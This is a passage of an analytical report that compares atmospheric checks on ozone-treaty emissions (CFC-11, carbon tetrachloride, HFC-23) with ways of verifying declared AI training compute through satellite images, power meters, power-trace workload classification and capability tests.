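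The 7-year figure depends on a forecast of demand. Factories use carbon tetrachloride to make hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), refrigerants that are replacing HFCs because they warm the climate much less. Reimann and colleagues expect carbon tetrachloride production to grow by 4 per cent a year until 2034 and then level off. If feedstock production and emissions kept growing until 2050 as they did over the past decade, the delay would be well over 10 years. But growth is not inevitable. Reported feedstock use of carbon tetrachloride fell by 1.6 per cent between 2023 and 2024, though one year is too short to establish a trend.

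### How much of the gap came from illegal production

Most of the original gap can be explained without cheating. About 22 of the 54 Gg came from overestimating emissions. Leaks from feedstock, by-products and old dumps explain much of the rest, and the treaty sets no limit on any of them. In 1990 the parties urged one another to minimise feedstock emissions but did not require factories to measure or report them. A government could therefore have filled in every form honestly while its factories emitted thousands of tons.

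Illegal CFC-11 production contributed a small part of the gap. Each ton of CFC-11 takes at least 1.12 tons of carbon tetrachloride to make, so the 40 to 70 Gg a year that the treaty's advisers think factories produced would have required 45 to 78 Gg. At a loss rate of 4.3 per cent, 2 to 3 Gg would have escaped each year. This leak is consistent with the temporary rise of about 4 Gg a year in eastern China's carbon tetrachloride emissions, but it is much too small to explain the global gap, which also began long before 2013 and continued after 2019.

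The same calculation exposes a weakness in the production figures. At the workshop, industry specialists estimated that the world produced 203 Gg of carbon tetrachloride in 2014, close to the 200 Gg that countries had reported for 2013. Their list of uses accounted for all 203 Gg, with none going to CFC-11 production, and they put China's entire output at 76.5 Gg. If illegal factories were already using tens of gigagrams a year, both figures left that amount out. The agreement between the figures is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the specialists drew partly on information from governments and the treaty's own advisers.

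A very large violation can thus add only a few gigagrams to emissions of the raw material, which is easy to miss among lawful leaks. Reimann and colleagues still attribute 21 Gg of carbon tetrachloride emissions in 2022 to old sites or unexplained sources. Nobody has shown or ruled out that some of it comes from prohibited production.

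## What makes the atmosphere an independent check, and what it misses

Scientists found the CFC-11 and carbon tetrachloride gaps without asking any government for access to its factories. They could do this because of how the gases behave and because several institutions in different countries measure them. The same method later revealed a gap in a third gas, HFC-23, after China reported destroying nearly all of what its factories generated. But the method detects only gas that has already escaped, and in much of the world nobody can trace it.

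### Why the method works

Some of the gas always gets out, as the CFC-11 and carbon tetrachloride cases showed. Factories and foam makers could capture more of it, but that costs money.

Winds spread the gas around the world, so scientists can measure global emissions from almost anywhere. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) used measurements from five stations, in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania. None was in China, which in 2017 made 68 per cent of the world's HCFC-22, the refrigerant whose production yields HFC-23 as a by-product.

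Only long-lived gases mix this evenly. HFC-23 lasts about 228 years, several times as long as CFC-11. But a long life also makes new emissions harder to detect, because they are small next to the old gas still in the air. The extra 13 Gg a year of CFC-11 was about a quarter of 1 per cent of the CFC-11 already there. A year's emissions of HFC-23 are about 3 per cent of the amount in the air, so a large error in the reports is much easier to detect.

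Scientists also need to know how quickly the gas disappears. An error in the lifetime distorted the carbon tetrachloride estimates for years, but it matters little for a gas that lasts for centuries. According to the Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, HFC-23 averaged 36.8 ppt in 2023, up 0.97 ppt from the year before. One ppt of HFC-23 is about 12.4 Gg, so the usual formula gives:

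Emissions = (0.97 × 12.4) + (36.8 × 12.4 ÷ 228) = 12.0 + 2.0 = 14.0 Gg a year

The published figure, from a more detailed model, is 14.2 ± 0.7 Gg. If the true lifetime were 20 per cent shorter, the simple estimate would rise by only 0.5 Gg.

No one has detected a natural source of CFC-11, which makes its industrial emissions easier to calculate from atmospheric measurements. Other industrial gases form less than 0.22 Gg of HFC-23 a year as they break down in the air. Methyl bromide, a fumigant that the treaty also controls, is harder to check because the ocean emits it too.

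Finally, the countries under suspicion did not control the instruments. Stations in South Korea and Japan recorded the CFC-11 plumes from eastern China, and NOAA and AGAGE compared readings based on separate standards. HFC-23 measurements have fewer independent checks, because the global estimates use surface data from AGAGE alone. The main cross-check is a Canadian satellite, SCISAT, which measured an average rise of 1.03 ppt a year from 2012 to 2024, compared with 1.07 ppt at AGAGE's stations.

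### Six tests for an independent signal

These properties suggest six tests for any evidence meant to check self-reported figures, whether from a country reporting chemicals or a developer reporting compute.

| Test | What it requires | How well CFC-11 measurements meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to avoid producing | The activity gives off the signal even when the party would rather hide it | Fairly well: some gas always escapes, but most can stay in foam for decades |
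| Measurable from outside | Others can detect the signal without the party's permission or data | Very well |
| Convertible into the counted quantity | A reliable calculation leads from the signal to the figure the party must declare | Well for emissions, poorly for production |
| Free of large confounders | Innocent causes are small, or analysts can subtract them | Well for a sudden change, less well for the level |
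| Attributable to a party | The evidence shows who is responsible | Only where a station is downwind |
| Timely | The evidence arrives soon enough to act on | Poorly: the first paper came out more than five years after emissions rose |

CFC-11 is the hardest gas to check, both on timing and on converting emissions into production, because the treaty limits production and not emissions. HFC-23 doesn't need that conversion because countries have to report how much of it they emit. Cheating is also harder with HFC-23, because a factory that burns the gas to keep it out of the air is doing what the treaty requires.

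### The HFC-23 gap

Over a century, a ton of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,700 tons of carbon dioxide. Factories that make HCFC-22 generate 1 to 4 tons of HFC-23 for every 100 tons of HCFC-22, unless they prevent it. From 2003 to 2014, developed countries paid factories in developing countries to destroy the gas under a United Nations scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, which verified the destruction. Emissions calculated from measurements of the air fell as expected, to 9.6 Gg in 2009. Between 1995 and 2014, these emissions differed from the figures based on reports by an average of only 0.7 ± 1.0 Gg a year.

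After the payments ended, China and India adopted their own programmes. China reported that it had prevented 45 per cent of its HFC-23 emissions in 2015, 93 per cent in 2016, 98 per cent in 2017 and 99.8 per cent in 2018. In October 2016 India ordered its HCFC-22 producers to incinerate the by-product. Stanley and colleagues calculated that global emissions would have dropped to 2.4 Gg in 2017 if the programmes had worked as reported. Emissions inferred from measured concentrations were 12.5 ± 0.7 Gg higher, and in 2018 they reached a record 15.9 ± 0.9 Gg. Stanley and colleagues estimated that developing countries had prevented about 4.7 Gg of emissions in 2017, whereas the reports from China and India implied 17.1 Gg.

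The gap is still open. In 2016 the parties had agreed the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the treaty. Since 2020 it has required countries that have ratified it to destroy by-product HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". These are the most recent comparisons:

| | Reported emissions (Gg) | All known sources (Gg) | Calculated from the air (Gg) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, 2023 | 0.9 | – | 5.6 ± 0.7 (eastern China only) |
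| World, 2024 | 1.0 | 1.5–3.5 | 14 ± 1 |

The world figures come from TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026). The middle column adds estimates for sources that parties do not have to include in those reports, such as plants that turn HCFC-22 into the raw materials for non-stick plastics. TEAP concludes that uncertainty in the atmospheric estimate is too small to explain the gap.

The treaty's advisers estimated that all known sources emitted 1.6 to 3.7 Gg in 2023. According to the formula, emissions at that level would have changed the concentration by between −0.03 and +0.14 ppt over the year, but it actually rose by 0.97 ppt.

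One of three possible explanations is secret HCFC-22 production, but it would have to be enormous. At the usual by-product rates, 12.5 Gg of HFC-23 would come from roughly 310 to 1,250 Gg of undeclared HCFC-22, while reported world production was 947 Gg in 2017. Another is that some other process emits much more HFC-23 than currently thought. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024) examined the main candidates in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* and found that even the highest published leak rates would account for only 1.5 Gg a year.

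The third explanation, that factories destroyed less than their governments reported, is the most likely. The gap grew from almost nothing in 2014 to about 15 Gg within five years, while reported destruction in developing countries rose by more than 15 Gg. Some of the reported destruction did happen, because the gap from 2015 to 2019 was about 4 Gg a year smaller than the amount reported destroyed.

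Publication did not bring the quick correction that followed the CFC-11 papers. Global emissions fell from 17 Gg in 2018–2019 to 14 Gg in 2022, mostly because of a decline in eastern China, and then stayed there through 2024. The 2023 gap of 11.4 to 12.8 Gg had the same warming effect as about 170 to 190 million tons of carbon dioxide. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, described such discrepancies as one of the more contentious issues at the parties' November 2025 meeting. A year later, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to voluntarily share emissions estimates based on air measurements.

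### What the stations cannot see

Scientists know the global total for HFC-23 much better than they know where it comes from. Regional estimates for 2023 add up to 6.1 ± 0.7 Gg, or 43 per cent of global emissions, which leaves about 8 Gg untraced. There are no estimates after 2019 for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States. India reported zero emissions from its HCFC-22 plants in 2021 and 2022, and no station could test the claim.

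But those five countries probably do not account for most of the missing gas. They reported generating only about 7 per cent of the world's by-product HFC-23 in 2023, or 1.7 Gg. Even if they had released all of it, more than 6 Gg would still be untraced. Some could come from parts of China that the Gosan station measures poorly. China generates 79 per cent of the reported total, and nobody knows what share of its emissions reaches the station. The rest could come from factories that understate how much HFC-23 they generate, or from a source that nobody has identified.

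Air measurements can improve estimates of one country's emissions while other countries' emissions remain largely unknown, as with CFC-12. Ma and colleagues used 6,814 measurements from 2024 to estimate that China's emissions had fallen by 72 per cent, from 12.7 ± 2.2 Gg in 2016 to 3.6 ± 0.8 Gg. This was 22.6 per cent of the global total. The rest, about 12 Gg, remains unattributed because other countries have either no estimates based on air measurements or only a few from before 2022.

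The untraced share used to be smaller. An earlier study with the same lead author, which Russell (2024) summarised for the magazine *Eos*, traced 28 per cent of CFC-12 emissions in 2011–2020 to China and left 63 per cent untraced. It also found emissions more than eight times as large as those in inventories. Untraced emissions may be legal, since old refrigerators worldwide still leak CFC-12, but a new illegal source in an unmonitored region would be hard to distinguish from those leaks.

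The favorable finding about China comes from three stations inside China, so it is less independent than a measurement from South Korea. There is no particular reason to distrust it. Chinese stations have also produced results awkward for the government, including the finding that carbon tetrachloride emissions were several times larger than inventories implied. Measurements at a station in Guangzhou put eastern China's HFC-23 emissions at 6.7 ± 3.1 Gg a year in 2021–2022, consistent with the Gosan results and far above what China reported.

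### Hidden gas and lawful leaks

How quickly an illegal factory shows up in the air depends on what its customers do with the gas. Suppose a factory makes 50 Gg a year. If foam makers lose a quarter of it straight away, emissions rise by 12.5 Gg a year, about as much as the CFC-11 rise. If the gas goes into sealed equipment that leaks 2 per cent a year, emissions rise by only 1 Gg in the first year and by about 5 Gg in the fifth. Unusual winds alone can shift an estimate by about 5 Gg, so the monitoring networks might not have detected the rise even by the fifth year, when products would hold roughly 240 Gg of illegal gas.

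Scientists who trace unexpected emissions to a region cannot tell from the gas whether anyone broke the rules, because lawful and illegal leaks look alike. For HFC-23, the phrase "to the extent practicable" also makes the legal limit uncertain. Projects supported by the treaty's Multilateral Fund treat it as a limit of 0.1 per cent of the main product's weight. Global HFC-23 emissions in 2023 were more than ten times that share of HCFC-22 production, but some came from permitted uses such as chip making and fire suppression, and a global ratio cannot show which factories, if any, exceeded the limit.

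The report by Montzka and colleagues concludes that the atmospheric data "do not currently provide insight as to why emissions continue". Finding out why takes factory records, inspections or people willing to talk, as it did with the Chinese foam makers.

### Who pays for the measurements

The Montreal Protocol has no monitoring network of its own and relies on measurements that national governments fund, mostly for climate and atmospheric research. The United States pays a large part of the cost, because NOAA runs one of the two global networks and NASA has long helped to fund the other. Two of the four co-chairs of the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel work for these agencies, according to NOAA's page on the 2026 assessment. The measurements are therefore independent of the countries that scientists have found emitting too much, but they depend heavily on US government funding.

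That dependence has become a concern. *One Glimmer of Hope from COP31* (Pardikar, 2026) reports that negotiators at the November 2026 climate conference agreed on the need to maintain and expand global climate monitoring, which US funding gaps threaten. In September, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) had warned that the network of ground stations tracking the ozone layer's recovery was shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). The WMO's annual ozone bulletin (WMO, 2026) also lists the importance of atmospheric monitoring for policy among its key messages.

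The warnings are weak evidence that gas sampling has declined, because neither is specifically about the stations that sample CFCs and HFCs, and many of the stations that track the ozone layer measure ozone itself. But the gas networks have few spare stations. Scientists calculate the difference in HFC-23 between the hemispheres from only two or three sites in each, so losing one would matter.

The parties have made some progress on adding stations since the CFC-11 discovery in 2018. In 2024 they decided to evaluate possible sites, and in 2025 they extended the work. By July 2026 their advisers had identified ten locations in southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and central South America, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had expressed interest in hosting stations. The Multilateral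 Fund had agreed to pay for pilot projects, and the European Union was trying to raise €4.5 million for at least three more stations. China was building its own large station and calibration facility.

Money was only part of the difficulty. Before the parties failed to reach a decision in November 2026, they had also been discussing who would govern the stations, who would be liable for them and how countries would share the data. India and Saudi Arabia had insisted in July that stations were voluntary and must not become a way of policing countries. Iran had asked whether neighbouring countries within range of a new station would also have to agree to it. The station at Gosan could measure China's emissions because South Korea did not need China's consent. If new stations needed their neighbours' approval, a country could block the station best placed to detect its unreported emissions.

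## Power, heat and satellite images as a check on declared compute

Nearly all the electricity used in computing turns into heat, so a large training run needs a big power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. Both are often visible in satellite images, which can reveal a large undeclared data centre. The images are much less useful for checking a declared figure, because the same building and the same power draw can correspond to very different amounts of training. Power meter readings can narrow the range, but getting them requires access to the site or to a utility's records.

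### What outsiders can see

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off, and each switch moves a small electric charge. Its power draw is roughly:

Power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead includes cooling and the power a chip draws when idle. Better chips and simpler arithmetic lower the energy per operation, but it never reaches zero.

The research group Epoch AI uses visible traces to track large data centres around the world. According to its *Methodology*, three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Free, low-resolution satellite images are good enough to show when builders clear the land and put on roofs, but counting the fans requires images with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less. Epoch AI also reads building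 and air-quality permits, which often list the generators and their capacity.

A finished building may still be empty. In August 2026 Epoch AI judged that one building at Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia was operating, partly because a satellite image showed coloured streaks on some cooling-tower fans, a sign that they were turning. Running equipment is also warm, so it can show up in infrared images, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site has started up. But as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, a government can keep drones out of its airspace, whereas satellites can photograph a site without permission.

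Permits and company announcements are less independent than images because the developer supplies the information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee. It found inconsistencies and concluded that official timelines and permits are not reliable enough to use alone.

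Unlike satellite images, meter readings come from the operator or the utility. A site that generates its own power may have no utility record. Inspectors can install their own meter, but only with permission.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Epoch AI starts from the cooling equipment. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, it worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates:

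IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak power ratio

IT power is the power that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Epoch AI usually assumes that the peak ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.2 at sites run by large cloud companies such as Google, and 1.4 elsewhere.

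At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

The method is not always this accurate. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be up to twice the estimate or as little as half. In practice, Epoch AI's estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 per cent of reference values from other sources, though this range slightly overstates the method's accuracy because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same values. It expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and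 estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

To convert a site's power into computing capacity, Epoch AI needs to know which chips the site contains. It often infers this from estimates of which chips the owner had bought by then. It expresses the result in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The capacity estimate is based only partly on the image, so it is less independent than the power estimate.

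Epoch AI's database covers 96 data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. Epoch AI estimates that the database included 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent. The project concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so the remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden.

### Converting energy into training compute

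Consider a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak in 16-bit arithmetic, or 4 × 10¹⁴ at 40 per cent utilisation. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kW, including cooling, the energy follows in three steps:

Chip time = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 69 million hours

Energy = 69 million hours × 1.4 kW = 97 GWh

Average power over 100 days = 97 GWh ÷ 2,400 hours = 40 MW

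The run would occupy about 29,000 chips.

Measurements support the figure of 1.4 kW per chip. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports that a server with eight H100s, rated by its maker at 10.2 kW, drew at most 8.4 kW during training, or 1.05 kW per chip. Adding Epoch AI's allowances of 14 per cent for other computing equipment and 20 per cent for cooling and power losses gives 1.44 kW per chip. The server's rated power would give 1.74 kW.

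Newer chips need less energy for the same work. Nvidia rates the B200 chips in its GB200 servers at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.2 kW each. Including Epoch AI's allowances for the rest of the server and the building brings the power to about 2.5 kW per chip. Both chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most leading developers now use for training.

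Whole sites differ even more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Inner Mongolia site has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the Nebraska site at 199,000 on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. This table gives the energy for the same 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, with 20 per cent added to the two sites' IT power:

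| Hardware | Arithmetic | Energy (GWh) | Power over 100 days (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 16-bit | 97 | 40 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 49 | 20 |
| B200 | 16-bit | 70 | 29 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 35 | 15 |
| Huawei's site, 2026 | 8-bit | 88 | 37 |
| Google's Omaha site, projected for 2028 | 8-bit | 18 | 8 |

An inspector would have to do the calculation in reverse, starting with the power and working out the training compute. Suppose a site draws 100 MW for 100 days, or 240 GWh. The first row below uses the original assumptions, and the next four rows change one of them at a time:

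| Assumption | Training compute (10²⁶ FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| H100s, 16-bit, 40% utilisation, all power used for training | 2.5 |
| Utilisation of 25% or 50% | 1.5 or 3.1 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 4.9 |
| B200s | 3.4 |
| Only a quarter of the power used for training | 0.6 |
| H100s, 16-bit, 25% utilisation, a quarter of the power | 0.4 |
| B200s, 8-bit, 50% utilisation, all the power | 8.6 |

The highest estimate is about 22 times the lowest, even though the energy is known exactly. The share of power used for training matters most because it could be as low as zero. Data centres also run finished models for users (*inference*), and a satellite image cannot distinguish this from training.

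### The smallest understatement that images could expose

Images alone cannot prove that a developer understated its compute at a known site that also serves users, because the developer can always attribute the unexplained power to inference or say that some of the chips were idle.

Even without that excuse, the error in the capacity estimate would hide a lot of compute. If Epoch AI estimates a site at 100 MW, an error of a factor of 1.4 means the site could be drawing 140 MW. Over 100 days, the extra 40 MW is enough for a run of about 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s, or nearly three such runs on B200s in 8-bit arithmetic.

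Satellite images are better at revealing an entire undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody has tried to hide them. In 100 days, a 10 MW site, the smallest that images could be expected to reveal, could train a model with about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 7 × 10²⁵ on B200s in 8-bit. Over a year, the same site could reach 0.9 to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Finding a data centre does not show that anyone trained a model there, so inspectors would still have to find out what it was used for.

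### How much computing a meter can rule out

A trusted meter on each chip would remove the error in the power estimate, but not the uncertainty about what the power did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much extra work an operator could hide from such a meter. They assumed that the inspector already knew that the declared work had really run. In simplified form, the limit is:

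Hidden work = (uncertainty in the energy of the declared work + uncertainty in the overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

An operator could hide undeclared work behind declared work because the energy used by the declared work is uncertain. On Nvidia A100 chips, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 across number formats from 32-bit to 8-bit. Even within one 16-bit format, it varied by a factor of two, depending mostly on the values that the chip was multiplying. An operator could do the declared work in a way that uses less energy, then use the energy saved for something else. But the hidden work also needs time on the chip, so a chip that is fully busy with declared work can't do any.

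In the worst case, meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do at peak speed in its declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. Real hardware may not reach this upper limit. But in matched tests of honest and cheating workloads, Kimpson and colleagues found that the cheating ones could use up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity for hidden work without drawing more energy than the honest ones. The 29,000 H100s in the earlier example have a peak capacity of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days. If the A100 result carried over to them, hidden work could add up to 10²⁶ FLOP.

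If inspectors reran the declared work on their own chips, the limit would fall to about 0.34. If they could also assume that the hidden work resembled a real language model and that the chips never went cold, it would fall to 0.059, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same example. But rerunning the work helps only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed. Otherwise the limit stays near 1, and no method of observing clock speed is ready for use. The measurements also come from single chips, and nobody has yet worked out the equivalent limit for a whole facility.

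### Telling training from other work

Power readings are more useful for identifying the kind of work than for measuring the amount. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. A single chip's power also dips briefly when it updates the model's parameters. Inference doesn't update parameters, and its power use usually varies less regularly.

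Researchers published four tests of this idea in 2026, using very different measurements. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the sensors built into nine types of Nvidia chip, which report power, temperature and similar readings once a second. It covered 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work. The chips supply the data, so an operator who controls the software could falsify it unless the hardware prevented tampering.

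Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe took ten million readings a second while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe, but with software that learned the pattern of the permitted work and flagged anything else, without being taught what training looks like.

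These three methods need sensors on individual chips. The fourth test, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), simulated a single meter for an entire facility. The meter needed to take only two readings a second, and the software tracked the rhythm of training as it sped up and slowed down.

| Study | Ordinary workloads | Disguised training |
| --- | --- | --- |
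| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% classified correctly | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated facility) | At least 96% of five-minute windows detected | Only 27% of windows in the worst case, but 87% of runs within a day |

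Disguising training takes extra time or compute. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The most effective disguise in the facility simulation varied the amount of work in each training step. It did not slow the chips, but small-scale tests suggest that a developer using it would need about 93 per cent more compute to train an equally good model.

The facility result is the most relevant to a treaty, because one meter is much easier to install than thousands of probes, but it also has the weakest evidence. Real facility data is proprietary, so all the power traces came from a model. In that model the training run accounted for 90 per cent of the site's peak computing power, so the result provides little evidence on whether the method could detect a small run hidden among a lot of inference. Processing a large batch of documents can produce a power rhythm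 similar to that of training, as can a chip's own power management. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute window also means about three false alarms a day, which is why Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from many windows before making any accusation.

Kimpson's result, the most accurate of the four, depends on an honest reference recording. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the system may raise constant alarms, and they will notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the system can learn to accept training and raise no alarm. The test also used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than the models a compute threshold is meant to catch.

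### Hiding a run in many small sites

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on finding data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that large sites are hard to hide because of the huge chillers that cool their chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track the chips. They expect secret data centres to be hard to find, and point out that developers can spread one training run over many sites.

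The size of the training run explains much of the disagreement. Epoch AI projected that the largest run could soon use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Hiding that many chips would take 250 sites of 10,000 chips each. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Six sites of about 5,000 chips would be enough, and each would draw about 7 MW, below the level at which satellites are reliable. Exchanging data between sites would slow the training somewhat. By 2028, according to the Omaha projection above, a single 8 MW site could do the same work.

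Small sites are hard to find because they look ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records because there are so many of them. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Other facilities also draw large, steady loads, including 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States.

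The 10 MW limit is uncertain. It comes largely from one experiment, in which software recognised every data centre above that size in satellite images and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide the sites in the experiment. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberate concealment could work even for 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart argue that developers build huge, visible sites now because nothing stops them, but a government breaking a treaty would have every reason to spread the work out.

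Spreading training over several sites can create a new signal, because the power draw of sites working in step should rise and fall together. *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes* (2026) describes a test with simulated data centres connected to a real-time model of a power grid. A small computer could tell from the power measurements whether the sites' loads were independent or linked. A grid operator could make this comparison without data from the developers, but it would have to know which sites to measure. The method would probably work less well for training that synchronises only occasionally. If a government were suspected of running the violation, the grid operator might also answer to that government.

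In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, such as putting power meters and other sensors inside declared data centres. They consider the search for hidden sites a separate problem, for which they look mainly to whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. This division fits the evidence on power well, since meters are useful at sites that inspectors can enter, and images are useful for finding large sites that they don't yet know about.

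### How power and heat do on the six tests

The six tests for an independent signal give different results for images and meters:

| Test | Satellite images | Meters at the site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to avoid producing | Well for large sites, poorly below about 10 MW | Very well: every operation uses energy |
| Measurable from outside | Very well | Poorly: inspectors need access |
| Convertible into the counted quantity | Poorly: answers can differ by a factor of 20 | Poorly without further checks |
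| Free of large confounders | Poorly: inference looks the same | Fairly well in early tests, less well against disguise |
| Attributable to a party | Well for the owner, less well for the user | Well for the site, less well if several companies share it |
| Timely | Well: construction is visible before training starts | Very well: detection takes seconds to a day |

Satellite images give results much faster than the CFC-11 measurements did. But it can be hard to tell from them which company is using a site, because AI companies often rent computing from cloud providers under secret contracts. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative.

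Atmospheric measurement has another advantage, which the table leaves out. Winds mix CFC-11, so scientists can infer from an unexplained rise in the world total that a source is missing. Analysts have no such total for the electricity that data centres use. They have to find the sites one by one and add them up, and they can't tell from the sum whether they have missed one. A count of all the chips that factories have made could provide an independent total for comparison.

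## What a model's observed capabilities reveal about its training compute

Anyone with access to a model can test what it does, without seeing the chips that trained it. Models generally become more capable when developers train them with more compute, so if a model performs much better than expected for its declared compute, the developer may have understated the figure. But training methods keep improving, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a good result came from better methods or from more compute.

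Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. With the developer and release date held constant, ten times as much training compute would raise a model's score from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent, while twice as much would raise it only to 56 per cent. A developer that declared half its true compute would therefore have six percentage points to explain, and could attribute them to better training data.

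Compute matters most for the strongest models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the top models' performance to it, largely because their compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period. This is good evidence that compute drives progress over several years, but it doesn't mean that anyone can work out one model's compute to within 10 or 20 per cent.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine compute and methods in a single quantity:

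Effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of FLOP, which is what the laws ask for. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from each FLOP, compared with some reference method. Capability tests can at best measure effective compute, so an inspector has to divide:

Physical compute = effective compute ÷ algorithmic efficiency

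Suppose tests show that a new model is as good as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train with last year's methods. Training it took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the new developer's methods are twice as efficient, or 10²⁵ FLOP if they are ten times as efficient.

The lifetime of CFC-11 plays a similar role in the ozone calculation to that of algorithmic efficiency in estimating training compute, but estimates of the lifetime differ by a factor of only about 1.6, and the true value hardly changes. Algorithmic efficiency changes every year, and developers treat their methods as trade secrets.

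### How fast training is becoming more efficient

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods and data at several sizes, so differences in capability came mainly from compute. They described the relationship with a straight line:

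Capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ *k*). With the central values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for *k*, the factor is about 6. It is very sensitive to *k*, which could be estimated from only 12 models. The value of *k* from the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, and the value from the Llama 3.1 family gives 20.

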